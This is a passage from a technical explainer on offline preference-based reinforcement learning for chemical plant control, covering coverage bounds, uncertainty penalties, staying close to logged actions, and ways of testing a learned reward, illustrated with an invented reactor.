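Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved how good a policy can be when people only compare recorded episodes. Their method keeps every candidate reward that explains the answers nearly as well as the best one does. It then picks the policy whose advantage over a set of reference episodes is largest under the least favourable of those rewards. Leaving out constants, the policy's shortfall against a target policy is at most about

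κ × C_r × √(k / N).

N is the number of comparisons, and halving the shortfall takes four times as many comparisons. The number k grows with the flexibility of the reward formula and the certainty the engineer wants.

C_r measures coverage for comparisons between episodes. For each candidate reward, the average error in comparing the target policy's episodes with reference episodes is divided by the root-mean-square error on the recorded pairs, and C_r is the largest of these ratios. It can be far smaller than one would expect from visit counts, because when the reward follows a simple formula, data from some states also help estimate it in others.

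Suppose the only unknown is the weight on off-specification minutes. Recorded hours typically differ by 5 such minutes, and an hour at 190 °C would have 2 fewer than the average reference hour. Any error in the weight therefore has 2/5 as much effect on the hour at 190 °C as on the recorded pairs, so C_r is 0.4, even though the log has no hours at that temperature. But if the engineer also allows for the fouling penalty in R′, one candidate has an error of 5 at 190 °C and no error on any recorded pair, so C_r is infinite. Removing R′ from the list would restore the guarantee, but the guarantee would be false if R′ were correct.

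The factor κ reflects how little nearly unanimous answers reveal about the size of a difference in reward. It equals 1 divided by the slope of the logistic curve at the largest possible difference, which gives 22 if episodes can differ by up to 3 points and 405 if they can differ by up to 6. Since the number of comparisons needed grows with κ², this doubling of the range multiplies that number by more than 300. In practice an engineer would choose closer pairs than this worst case assumes, so the formula is more useful for identifying what the shortfall depends on than for estimating its size.

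This version of the theorem assumes that the plant's response to every action is known exactly. Zhan and colleagues extend it to a fitted plant model, which adds an error term with its own coverage factor.

### Is a verdict on a whole shift enough?

Operators usually judge whole episodes, while a policy chooses an action at every step. It therefore matters whether the log must cover whole episodes or only individual steps. Suppose each hour of an eight-hour shift falls in the 180 to 185 °C band independently, with a probability of 60% under the learned policy and 2% in the log. An hour in the band is then 30 times as likely under the learned policy as in the log, and a full shift in the band is 30⁸, or about 660 billion, times as likely.

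Zhan and colleagues proved that whole-episode coverage can be exponentially worse in this way, and that covering each step is not always enough, even when the true reward is a sum over steps. In their setting, the two episodes in a pair may come from different sources, and only one source has to cover the good policy.

Covering each step is not always enough. Suppose every episode in a log lasts two hours, and crews go from hot to normal in half the episodes and from normal to hot in the other half. A policy that runs hot in both hours has a ratio of only 2 at each step. But if running hot is worth the same in either hour, all the logged episodes have the same total value, so comparing them cannot show whether running hot is good or bad.

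More recent work is more encouraging, but under narrower assumptions. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, focus mainly on training language models, but their theorems apply to any sequence of decisions. They show that covering each step is enough if both episodes come from a single logged policy that chooses each action from the current state alone, and if the next state depends only on the current state and action.

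Their argument starts from the possibility that a learned reward overrates the first half of a shift and underrates the second, so that its totals look right. Once the state at midday is fixed, knowing what happened earlier doesn't help predict what happens later. The errors in the two halves therefore vary independently, and their variations cannot cancel in every recorded shift. If the totals are accurate across many shifts that pass through the same midday state, the errors in each half must be nearly constant. A new policy that passes through familiar states therefore cannot build up a large error by joining the halves differently.

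The invented log breaks these conditions because what a crew does in the second hour depends on what it did in the first. An engineer could fix this by adding "hot in the last hour" to the state, but the log would then have no case of running hot after a hot hour, and C would be infinite. Real operators also act on what they remember, such as how hard the last shift pushed a compressor. If the log omits that information, its coverage can look better than it is.

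Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out the cost of whole-episode scores more exactly. They use an inequality under which

average total error under the policy ≤ √(H × C) × root-mean-square total error in the log,

where H is the number of steps. For the eight-hour shift with C at 30, the factor is about 15. Using whole-episode coverage instead would give 810,000.

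Ren and Xie prove that a log with one score per episode can need about H times as many episodes as a log with a score at every step, or eight times as many for a shift of eight hourly steps. No algorithm can avoid this increase in general. Their worst case has only two actions and no randomness in how the system responds, so the increase comes purely from combining eight scores into one. With comparisons, the number of episodes needed depends on H and C in the same way, multiplied by constants that depend on how people answer.

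These results apply when the operators' goal is a sum, but some goals are not sums. For example, a start-up might count as a success only if every step goes right. Ren and Xie prove that the number of episodes needed to learn such a goal from whole-episode results can double with each added step, even when C is no more than 2. By their formula, getting within one-eighth of the best success rate could take more than 256 recorded start-ups if there are 10 steps and more than 262,000 if there are 20, while the investigators at Texas City had records of 19.

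A plant is unlikely to be that bad, because the worst case assumes that the log gives no hint of which step failed, and alarms and readings usually give one. But the result is a good reason to ask operators where a start-up went wrong as well as whether it did.

### What simulated questions can and cannot remove

Pace and colleagues put the two errors into one formula for each way of asking questions. If operators compare recorded episodes, the policy's shortfall against the best possible one is at most

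H × R_max × C_T × √(m / N_o) + 2 × α × κ × C_R × √(k / N_p).

The part before the plus sign concerns the plant model. N_o is the number of steps in the log, and m grows with the model's flexibility. C_T compares the model's prediction error under the best policy with its error on the log, and never exceeds the ratio of visits, C.

The product H × R_max appears because prediction errors add up over an episode. If we replace the model's predictions with the real plant one step at a time, each replacement changes the expected total by at most the prediction error at that step times R_max, the largest possible total. If the predicted probabilities are off by 0.01 at each of eight steps and the largest possible total is 100, these errors can cause a loss of up to 8 points.

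Everything after the plus sign concerns the reward. N_p is the number of comparisons, and κ and k have the same meanings as before. The factor α is 1 if the software picks recorded pairs at random and may be lower if it picks the most uncertain ones. C_R is the uncertainty about comparisons that involve the best policy, divided by the average uncertainty about recorded pairs. With R and R′ as the only candidates and 190 °C as the best temperature, the average uncertainty about recorded pairs is zero, so C_R is infinite.

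For the simulated runs that Sim-OPRL chooses, the limit is

H × R_max × C_T × √(m / N_o) + 2 × κ × √(k / N_p).

The reward term no longer contains C_R, so it doesn't depend on how often those conditions appear in the log. The software now asks about the most uncertain comparison among the policies that could be best according to the plant model. No other comparison among those policies is more uncertain, so answering these questions also limits the uncertainty about the best of them.

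C_T remains in the formula because the operators' answers don't change the plant model. At 190 °C, C_T may well be infinite, in which case the formula gives no guarantee, however many runs the operators judge. A physics-based model with only a few unknown parameters could keep C_T finite, for the same reason that a simple reward formula keeps C_r small, but only if its physics is complete.

The formula also shows how model error uses up operators' time. Let ε be the loss that the engineer will tolerate and ε_T the loss due to the plant model. The reward error has to fit into what remains, so the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to

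1 / (ε − ε_T)².

With ε = 10 on a scale of 100, an ε_T of 5 leaves 5 points for reward error. An ε_T of 8 leaves only 2, and operators have to answer 6.25 times as many questions as when ε_T is 5. At 9, they have to answer 25 times as many as at 5. Since ε_T shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, reducing it from 8 to 5 takes about 2.6 times as much logged data, if the new data are as informative as the old. If a plant has years of unused records, adding data may be easier than asking operators more questions.

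ε_T is not a strict minimum, because the two errors occasionally cancel. Pace and colleagues give an example with two actions, one of which succeeds 80% of the time and the other 40%. The log says little about the better action, so a cautious policy that knows the true reward picks the worse one. A policy that is unsure about the reward too gives both actions a worst-case value of zero, and may pick the better one by chance. An engineer obviously shouldn't plan on this.

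### Which logs worked best

Pace and colleagues also varied the size of the log. With a larger log, the plant model for their five-state test problem was more accurate, and fewer comparisons were needed to get within 20 points of the best policy. This held for both recorded and simulated questions, as the formulas predict.

The methods generally did best with logged data from a nearly optimal policy, in tests that ranged from the best possible policy to a very poor one. Poor data seldom included the states that mattered, so more comparisons were needed. Perfectly optimal data also caused trouble, because every episode contained the same states and actions. That left nothing to compare, and the software could learn neither the reward nor the plant's responses well. The models of both were most accurate with data of middling quality, which were the most varied. The most accurate models did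 not always produce the best policies, because accuracy matters most in the states the best policy visits.

They repeated the test on the simulated two-legged runner. The table shows how many comparisons each method needed to get within 20 points of the best policy, with the score after 30 comparisons in brackets:

| Who produced the log | Random recorded pairs | Most uncertain recorded pairs | Simulated runs |
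|---|---|---|---|
| A policy acting at random | 108 (17) | 71 (47) | 50 (49) |
| A mediocre policy | 63 (43) | 49 (63) | 36 (69) |
| A mediocre policy and an expert | 47 (57) | 45 (72) | 30 (80) |

Better logs helped every method, most of all when the questions were random. With simulated runs, the number of comparisons fell from 50 to 30. After 30 comparisons, simulated runs beat the most uncertain recorded pairs by 2 to 8 points, but with only six runs per method, this difference could be due to chance.

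A well-run plant's log probably resembles the perfectly optimal log more than any row of this table. Its operators are competent, and they and the controllers keep conditions nearly constant, although disturbances and differences between crews add some variety. An engineer choosing data might therefore do better to include a period with several feeds or an inexperienced crew than to keep only the smoothest months.

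### Would a plant meet the assumptions?

The guarantees for comparisons share most of their assumptions, and a plant would strain nearly all of them:

| Assumption | On a plant |
|---|---|
| Rewards have a known upper and lower limit | Yes, if the engineer sets them |
| The true reward is among the candidates | Only if the engineer has thought of everything that matters, including fouling |
| The true plant is among the candidate models | Approximately at best, and less so as equipment ages |
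| The recorded state contains everything that affects the next one | Rarely, because feed quality and deposits often go unmeasured |
| Episodes are independent and come from an unchanging source | No, because consecutive hours are related and procedures change |
| Answers follow the Bradley-Terry model applied to summed reward | Roughly, though people may also judge how well the crew acted |
| The log covers a good policy | Probably for small changes to normal operation, but not for running at 190 °C |

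Some of these can be improved. Episodes from widely separated days are closer to independent, and leaving out the months before a major refit makes the source more stable.

Missing candidates are more dangerous because they cause no disagreement for the software to detect, just like a mistake shared by all the fitted plant models. If the engineer's list of rewards leaves out fouling, the software may report a small uncertainty for a reward that is wrong by 5 points an hour. A small C_r or C_T therefore means only that the logged data are enough to distinguish between the listed possibilities. Someone who knows the plant has to judge whether the list leaves out anything important.

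## What limits the damage from errors in the reward and the plant model?

Engineers can limit the damage from these errors by reducing the estimated reward where the models are uncertain, keeping the policy close to logged actions, or giving less weight to later rewards where estimates disagree. Each method has improved policies in simulated tests. But engineers cannot tell from the log alone how strongly to apply these methods, and most of them can miss an error that all the models share.

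### Subtracting points for uncertainty

Sim-OPRL, the method in which operators compare simulated runs, picks its final policy by maximising the simulated total of

R̂(s, a) − λ_R u_R(s, a) − λ_T u_T(s, a).

R̂ is the average prediction of five reward models, and u_R is the largest difference between any two of their predictions. u_T is the largest difference between any two plant models' predictions of the next state, converted into points of reward. The weights λ_R and λ_T set how much each penalty counts. When choosing questions, Sim-OPRL subtracts only the plant penalty.

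Suppose the software compares two policies for the invented reactor, with both weights equal to λ. All figures are averages per hour:

| Policy | R̂ | u_R | u_T | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | 11 | 2 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 9.25 |
| Familiar | 8.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 8.0 | 8.25 |

The familiar policy scores higher at λ = 1 and the hot policy at λ = 0.5. They tie at about λ = 0.83, and the log contains nothing that determines whether λ should be above or below that value.

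There is a case for λ = 1 if the penalties are at least as large as the real errors, because each policy's true score is then no lower than its penalised score. The familiar policy has a penalised score of 8.5 − 0.5 = 8.0, and the software picks the policy with the highest penalised score, so the chosen policy will earn at least 8.0 points an hour. The familiar policy can earn at most 8.5 + 0.5 = 9.0, so the chosen policy can be at most 1 point an hour worse.

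However, disagreement between models may be much smaller than their real errors. Pace and colleagues say that nobody can calculate the exact amount of caution their theory requires, so users have to set it. They used 0.5 for the plant penalty and 0.1 for the reward penalty on two small problems, and 1 for both on the sepsis simulator.

Keeping the two weights separate makes sense because operators' answers can reduce only the reward uncertainty. If more answers cut the hot policy's u_R from 2 to 0.5 and left R̂ at 11, the policy would score 9.0 at λ = 1 and rank first. Reducing u_T would require better plant data or better physics in the plant model.

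Pace and colleagues tested removing these penalties on their five-state problem, using a log of 40 episodes that did not show how to reach one of the states. Performance fell when they left the penalties out of the final policy, and also when they left the plant penalty out of the simulated runs. They report these results only as curves, for a tiny problem they designed themselves, so the test shows that the penalties can matter but gives little evidence of how much.

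The simulated polymer reactor gives stronger evidence, because subtracting three times the uncertainty prevented every failed start-up there. But that weight does not carry over to other ways of estimating uncertainty. When Chan and colleagues changed the formula that relates uncertainty to distance from the data, the controller needed a weight of at least 3 to stay within the logged range, and it then held the temperature 2 °C away from its target.

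They also warn against reading too much into a weight of 3. For one action chosen in advance, it gives a 99.87% chance that the true expected return is above the cautious estimate, if the uncertainty estimate is correct. But the software compares several hundred actions and picks the one that looks best. If 300 actions had independent errors, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one had a true expected return below its cautious estimate. Similar actions have similar errors, so the real chance is probably lower, but it is well above the 0.13% for a single action.

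### Staying close to logged actions

Another approach is to penalise unfamiliar actions directly. HOFLON, the method of Durkin and colleagues, trains a neural network to compress logged combinations of state and action and then reconstruct them. The network reconstructs unfamiliar combinations badly, so HOFLON subtracts the reconstruction error from an action's predicted return.

When Chan and colleagues removed this penalty, 4 of 15 start-ups failed. This is surprising because, at one recorded moment, the penalty varied by only 0.024 points across the possible actions, while the predicted return varied by 247. It could change the choice only between actions with almost equal predicted returns, but that was enough to make the runs diverge from the first move. A penalty this small would not offset even a one-point overestimate of an unfamiliar action's return.

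Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2022), in *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let operators adjust the closeness themselves. Their software first learns to imitate the logged policy. It then trains a new policy to maximise, at each step,

f × predicted reward − (1 − f) × (distance from the imitated action)².

The predicted reward is the lowest of the predictions from several plant models. The setting f controls how far the policy can depart from what operators did. At 0 the policy only imitates them, and at 1 it maximises reward without regard to their actions. The software trains one policy for all values of f, so operators can change f while the policy is running, without retraining it.

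For the invented reactor, suppose operators normally run at 175 °C, the model predicts 0.2 points for each extra degree, and the penalty is 0.02 points per squared degree. The best departure from 175 °C is then 5f / (1 − f) degrees. At f = 0.5, the policy runs at 180 °C, well within the logged temperatures. At f = 0.75, it runs at 190 °C. The temperature rises faster as f increases, and moving f from 0.65 to 0.70 is enough to take the reactor past 185 °C.

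Swazinna and colleagues suggest starting at zero, raising f by 0.05 at a time, and going back one step as soon as performance drops. They worked out where this rule would stop on three logs from the Industrial Benchmark, the simulated control problem. For comparison, they applied a similar rule to MOPO, a method that penalises uncertainty and needs a separately trained policy for each setting. Scores closer to zero are better:

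| Policy that produced the log | Final f | Score | MOPO's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, with 40% random actions | 1.0 | −102.4 | −107.2 |
| Mediocre, with no random actions | 0.2 | −70.8 | −87.8 |
| Expert, with 60% random actions | 0.35 | −58.9 | −72.4 |

The right amount of freedom depends on the log. A plant log probably most resembles the middle row, where the rule stopped early. MOPO did worse partly because its separately trained policies behaved erratically from one setting to the next, so the rule stopped after at most one step.

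However, detecting a drop in performance requires running the policy. Following this rule on a plant would mean trying new actions, so only the training is offline.

The behaviour that the software stays close to must also be sensible. Swazinna and colleagues mention that imitation may be difficult if different people ran the system at different times. If one crew holds a valve at 20% and another at 60%, software that minimises the squared error will settle on 40%, which neither crew would choose.

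Small departures from operators' actions can also add up. A policy that heats the reactor slightly more than operators would, hour after hour, can push it above 185 °C even though each action is close to theirs. An engineer should therefore check which states the policy reaches as well as which actions it takes.

### Counting the future for less

Most reinforcement learning multiplies the value of the future by a discount factor γ, usually just below 1:

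Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ V(s′).

OPRIDE, the method that looks for questions relevant to finding the best policy, lowers the discount factor γ where its value estimates disagree. In each batch of data, it sets γ to 0.7 for the 30% of steps with the largest disagreement. The policy then gains less from future rewards that depend on an uncertain step.

Suppose heating the reactor and leaving it alone both earn 10 points now, but heating leads to a future worth 80 and leaving it alone leads to one worth 70. With γ at 0.99, heating scores 89.2 and leaving it alone scores 79.3. If the software's estimate for heating is uncertain and it lowers γ to 0.7 for that step, heating scores only 66.

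Yang and colleagues tested this on simulated robot-arm tasks with ten questions each. The middle column is for a method that lowers uncertain rewards instead of the discount factor:

| Task | No protection | Lower reward | Lower discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick from a bin | 31.9 | 53.4 | 71.9 |
| Press a button behind a wall | 58.8 | 59.4 | 77.2 |
| Close a door | 65.1 | 62.4 | 72.3 |
| Close a tap | 57.8 | 46.2 | 59.4 |
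| Insert a peg | 16.8 | 12.4 | 13.8 |
| Reach a point | 82.0 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| Sweep an object | 8.0 | 8.0 | 28.7 |

Lowering the discount factor helped on six of the seven tasks, though by less than two points on two of them. It raised the average score from 45.8 to 58.1, while lowering the reward raised it only to 46.6. Yang and colleagues also report a comparison with a much larger advantage for the discount adjustment, but there it also benefits from OPRIDE's better questions.

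The score also depends on the settings here. With OPRIDE's own questions, the bin-picking score was 93.3 when γ was 0.7 for the uncertain steps, but 72.1 at 0.5 and 70.9 at 0.95. Applying the lower γ to 10% of the steps instead of 30% gave 71.4, and applying it to 50% gave 73.2. The researchers could find the best settings by running policies in the simulator, which an engineer with only a log could not do.

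This protection has two weaknesses that matter for plants. First, it is cautious only if future rewards are positive. If the two futures were worth −80 and −70 instead, lowering γ to 0.7 would make the uncertain one look better, because its value would become −56 while the other's would be −69.3. Comparisons do not determine where zero lies on the reward scale, so the engineer should shift the learned reward until its lowest possible value is zero. Second, a lower discount factor also shrinks delayed harm. If a policy passes through ten uncertain hours in a row, a fouling penalty at the end of them counts for only about 3% of its size.

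### When all the models agree

Reward models can all make the same mistake, as the plant models did with the steam valve. If five reward models are trained on recorded hours that never show fouling, all five may give the simulated hour at 190 °C the same score, 5 points too high. Then u_R is zero, so the penalty is zero no matter how large λ_R is.

Disagreement between the plant models might still keep the reactor cool, but only by chance, because those models don't account for fouling either. OPRIDE's adjustment would fail in the same way, since its value estimates come from the reward models. None of the tests described above isolates this failure.

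Measures of distance from the log are more dependable here. Penalising departures from logged actions discourages a jump to 190 °C even if nobody has thought of fouling. The uncertainty estimate that Chan and colleagues used is also designed to grow with distance from the log. It was typically 4.3 points on logged start-ups held out of the training data, and it rises towards about 481 far from any data.

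Software can measure distance from the logged data only in the variables it receives. After a change of catalyst, the temperatures and flows may resemble those in the log even though the reaction has changed. A policy can also move outside the logged data in a variable that nobody is watching. One of HOFLON's inputs was the accumulated error between each measurement and its set point. In the logged start-ups, the controllers hit their limits and stopped accumulating error. The learned controller kept accumulating it, and this input soon reached values that were not in the log. Chan and colleagues left this input out of their version.

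### Does caution preserve bad habits?

This caution can also preserve what operators already do when a change would be better. Suppose every recorded start-up includes a 30-minute hold, and the models predict that a 20-minute hold would gain 1 point, with an uncertainty of 1.5 points. At λ = 1, the software will keep the longer hold. Next year's log will then also contain only 30-minute holds, so the uncertainty will be the same and the software will reject the change again. Durkin and colleagues acknowledge that strict limits on unfamiliar actions can prevent improvements.

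Worse, familiar does not mean safe. At Texas City, a penalty on unfamiliar states would have favoured the crews' usual high tower level.

The objection is weaker when the log contains some variety. On the simulated polymer reactor, the logged start-ups scored 10,414 on average, while the cautious controller's median was 13,464. Durkin and colleagues' controller did better on average than the best logged run, both on this reactor and on a simulated paper machine. Neither controller needed many new responses, because it could choose the best of many recorded ones at each moment. But the reactor's log came from controllers with randomly chosen tunings, and a log from crews who all follow one procedure would offer less choice.

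There is also some evidence from real plants. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) trained a controller using only stored data and a simulator fitted to that data. Four large coal-fired power plants in China adopted the controller, and it improved their combustion efficiency. Engineers could define and measure the controller's goal, so this does not show that a reward learned from operators would work as well.

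None of this helps with the 30-minute hold. The best answer is for the plant to try small departures under supervision. Operators could cut the hold to 27 minutes, watch what happens, and add the result to the log, which would start to reduce the uncertainty about shorter holds.

### Learning from the log, then from a few new runs

Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine a log with new runs in a method called BRIDGE:

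1. Imitate the logged policy, and fit a plant model.
2. Keep only the policies that would produce episodes similar to the imitation's.
3. Choose two of the remaining policies and run both on the real system.
4. Ask a person which run was better, update the reward, and return to step 3.

BRIDGE leaves the offline setting at step 3. It did better than both imitation alone and learning from comparisons without a log on four simulated tasks in which a program answered the questions.

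The allowed distance from the imitation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of recorded episodes, so a large log should leave few policies to try. But this assumes that the log comes from an optimal expert. Macuglia and colleagues tested how much that matters by replacing some of the expert's actions with random ones on a small grid task. The table shows the percentage of candidate policies that remained after step 2:

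| Recorded episodes | All actions correct | 10% random | 20% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 80 | 28.9 | 66.3 | 92.0 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | 65.6 | 95.4 |

When one action in five was wrong, even 1,000 episodes ruled out almost nothing. Operators' mistakes are unlikely to be random, but consistent mistakes could be worse, because the method might narrow the search around them. Macuglia and colleagues also found that a limit set too tight excludes the best policies, while a loose one loses most of the benefit of having a log.

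A run can also be unsafe even when the policy stays within the limit. BRIDGE measures similarity by the Hellinger distance, which is 0 if two policies produce the same episodes equally often and 1 if they never produce the same episode. A policy at a distance of 0.1 from the logged policy could have a 2% chance per run of causing an accident that the logged policy never caused. Step 3 is also designed to pick the pair of policies with the most uncertain results, which is efficient in a simulator, but a plant manager would want the policies with the most predictable results.

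The number of runs is another obstacle. On the robot tasks, each round used ten pairs of new runs, so a single round of start-ups would take 20 start-ups. Two versions of an ordinary hour would be much easier to arrange.

Some industrial projects have already learned from more than logged data. Bloor and colleagues describe a temperature controller for an industrial distillation column that learned first from historical data and then from the running column. This is easier to reconcile with the warning against partly trained controllers in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* if the policy starts by imitating the operators, changes one thing at a time, and needs an operator's approval for each change, as the controller at the Japanese chemical plant did at first.

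Small steps are safest when harm grows gradually and shows up soon. Suppose operators agree to run the invented reactor at 186 °C. They will know within hours whether the change increases output, but they will not know whether it fouls the vessel until the next cleaning. If they raise the temperature by another degree every week, they could reach 190 °C before anyone inspects the vessel.

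## How can a learned reward be tested before it controls a plant?

Engineers can test a learned reward on new answers from operators, use the log to estimate how a policy trained on the reward would perform, and ask experts to review the reward's weights and the behaviour it favours. They can also run the policy beside operators without giving it control. These tests catch many mistakes, but none can confirm the reward in conditions missing from the log. Good performance is also limited evidence that the reward is right, because offline learning sometimes produces a good policy from a meaningless reward. A few controllers trained on logs have run real equipment, but engineers wrote their rewards rather than learning them from data.

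### Good policies from meaningless rewards

Shin and colleagues took 17 standard offline tasks and replaced every reward in the log with the log's average reward, or with zero. The rewards then contained no information about the goal. Even so, the researchers found only five tasks on which the loss of the true reward did enough damage to make the task a useful test. This table shows raw scores for six of the 17 tasks, averaged over three runs:

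| Task | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner), mediocre log | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot), mediocre log | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 |
| Flow Ring (traffic on a ring road), random log | −42.5 | −42.9 | −44.3 | −166.2 |
| Flow Merge (merging traffic), random log | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 |
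| Maze2D, small maze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 |
| Maze2D, medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |

The algorithm behind these figures partly explains them. It copies recorded actions, giving more weight to those that earned more than expected. If every reward is zero, no action earns more than expected, so the algorithm just copies the log. That works well if the log records competent behaviour, as most plant logs do. The maze logs record a robot travelling to random places, so copying them does not lead to the goal.

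Copying the logged behavior doesn't fully explain why policies trained on wrong rewards can perform well. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms, using the true reward and three wrong ones: zero everywhere, random numbers, and the true reward with its sign reversed. On some hopper logs, policies trained on wrong rewards beat both the logged policy and a direct copy of it, and a few also beat policies trained on the true reward.

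The cause is pessimism, which makes the software favour actions that keep the system in familiar situations for as long as possible. Li and colleagues call this the survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves this problem:

maximise the total of r̃, without ever leaving the states and actions in the log,

where r̃ is the reward in the data, right or wrong. A wrong reward can therefore choose only among policies that stay within the log. If all of those are good, the wrong reward does little harm.

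In one example, a robot on a grid had to reach a key and avoid lava. Recording stopped whenever the robot touched lava, but a robot that reached the key could stay there forever, so long episodes tended to end near the key. A robot that directly copied the log failed, but one trained with the pessimistic algorithm went to the key even when the reward penalised doing so, because the algorithm treated episodes that stopped early as the worst.

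Hopper episodes similarly end when the robot falls. HalfCheetah episodes all last 1,000 steps, so their length carries no information. On HalfCheetah, policies trained on wrong rewards usually did no better than copying. Wrong rewards also did more harm when the log was varied, because policies had more ways to stay within it.

A plant log has the same bias if emergency shutdowns cut episodes short. A cautious policy could then learn to avoid shutdowns from almost any reward. That is good for safety, but it makes a year without a shutdown weak evidence that the reward matches operators' aims. On the invented reactor, a cautious policy trained on R with its sign reversed would still stay below 185 °C. It would make less product and more waste, but every hour would resemble something in the log.

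Li and colleagues therefore recommend training policies on wrong rewards as a check. They measure the log's helpful bias as

best possible score / (best possible score − worst score from a wrong reward).

If the best possible score is 100 and the three wrong rewards lead to scores of 90, 85 and 80, the bias is 100 / (100 − 80) = 5. If the worst score were 20 instead of 80, the bias would be only 1.25. When the bias is high, good performance is poor evidence that the reward is correct. Nobody knows a plant's true reward, so the scores would have to come from another trusted source, such as operators' judgements of simulated runs.

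### When better predictions do not improve the policy

Better predictions of people's answers did not bring a better policy on the medium maze, and a larger set of tasks shows the same mismatch. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared five ways of learning a reward on 12 simulated tasks, using 60 comparisons per task, all answered by a program. The learned rewards differed clearly in how much probability they gave to the correct answers for unseen pairs. But policies trained on them performed about equally well, and matched or came slightly below policies trained on the true reward.

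The survival instinct probably does not explain everything, because policies trained on zero rewards did worse on most of the tasks. Another possible reason is that predictions depend on the size of reward differences, while the best policy depends mainly on their order. Suppose a learned reward is twice the true one. If episode A's true reward is 1.5 points higher than episode B's, operators prefer A 82% of the time, but the learned reward predicts 95%. Its predictions are overconfident, but doubling every reward does not change which policy is best.

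The opposite can also happen, as with R and R′, which predict the same answers for every recorded pair but lead to different policies.

Engineers have a similar problem with models of equipment. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reviews work on forecasting and control and finds that researchers rarely connect a forecast's accuracy to the energy it saves.

### Testing on new answers

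Even so, an engineer should always set aside some comparisons and check how well the learned reward predicts them. Poor predictions can mean that the reward fits the training answers too closely, or that its formula leaves out something operators care about during normal operation.

The target accuracy should allow for operators' inconsistency. If they prefer the better episode 82% of the time, even the true reward will predict only 82% of their answers. Asking some questions twice helps to estimate this limit, because operators who are right 82% of the time will repeat their answer in about 70% of cases, provided they do not remember it. With only 100 answers and a measured accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so the test cannot distinguish a 78% accurate reward from an 82% accurate one.

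Only 2% of the reactor's logged hours lie between 180 and 185 °C, so about 4 in 100 random pairs of hours will include one from that band. If the new policy would spend most of its time there, the engineer should include many more such pairs in the test. The test hours should also come from different days than the training hours, because neighbouring hours share feed, crew and equipment faults.

### Estimating a policy's value from the log

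An engineer can also estimate how a new policy would perform by giving more weight to recorded episodes in which operators acted as the policy would. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* suggests estimating a policy's value from logs as a check for plants, which have plenty of records and face high costs if an untested controller fails.

Engineers need an estimate of this kind even to decide when to stop training. Sobhani, Elmaz and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Data-driven Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fed-batch Process Control*, trained a controller on 44 laboratory runs of a chemical reaction, using a reward they wrote for following set points. With data from both recipes they had used, performance peaked after 1,000 training steps and then declined. They could see the decline because they had a simulator, but an engineer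 with only the log would need another way to detect it.

The basic reweighting formula is

estimated value = (1/n) Σ wᵢ Gᵢ, with wᵢ = Π π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_log(aₜ | sₜ).

Here n is the number of recorded episodes and Gᵢ is the total reward of episode i. The episode's weight wᵢ is the product of one ratio for each step. Each ratio is the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the logged policy's. The plant's response is the same under both policies, so it cancels out.

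Suppose operators raise the reactor's heat in 20% of hours, whatever the conditions, and the new policy would do so in 60%. Hours with extra heat score 11 on average and the others score 10. An hour with extra heat gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, and any other hour gets 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. For 100 recorded hours, the estimate is

(20 × 3 × 11 + 80 × 0.5 × 10) / 100 = 10.6,

which is exactly what the new policy would earn if each hour were a separate decision.

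Over an eight-hour shift, however, the ratios multiply. A shift with extra heat every hour gets a weight of 3⁸ = 6,561, and one with none gets 0.5⁸ = 0.004. The estimate then depends almost entirely on a few shifts. Shifts with extra heat every hour would make up 1.7% of all shifts under the new policy, but only about one in 390,000 under the logged policy, so the log will probably contain none.

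A standard rule of thumb divides the number of episodes by the average squared weight. The result is roughly how many episodes run by the new policy itself would be equally informative. For 1,000 recorded episodes in this example, it gives:

| How often the new policy raises the heat | One decision per episode | Eight decisions | 24 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of hours | 985 | 883 | 689 |
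| 60% of hours | 500 | 4 | Less than 1 |

Reweighting therefore works well for small changes but fails for large ones. Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but biases it towards the logged policy. The engineer also has to estimate π_log. Actions missing from the log and hidden confounders remain a problem, as they are for "what if" estimates.

If the learned reward supplies the scores, even a perfect estimate shows only how many points the policy earns, not whether those points reflect what operators want. It is more useful to apply the weights separately to tonnes, off-specification minutes and valve moves, so that operators can look at the expected mix and say whether they would want it.

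### Asking experts to look for mistakes

Operators can inspect the behaviour that scores highest under the learned reward, as when ReQueST shows them its highest-scoring simulated runs. A simpler version needs no simulator. The engineer sorts the recorded hours by learned reward and shows operators the top 20 and the bottom 20, without saying which is which. If the top group includes hours when the plant was idle, the reward probably gives too much weight to avoiding valve moves.

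The engineer can also simulate two policies, one trained on the learned reward and the other, as a baseline, on zero rewards, and show operators the results without saying which is which. If the operators have no preference, the learned reward may have added nothing useful. This comparison is only as reliable as the plant model.

Expert review of the weights can catch a different kind of mistake, as the interview with Dow's planner did. It would also have exposed the negative weights that came from the sluggish reactor controller. Weights are easiest to judge when stated as trades, such as "five off-specification minutes cancel one tonne". This works for a reward with a few named terms, but not for a neural network with thousands of settings. For a network, the engineer can change one quantity in a recorded hour, such as off-specification minutes, and show experts how much the score changes.

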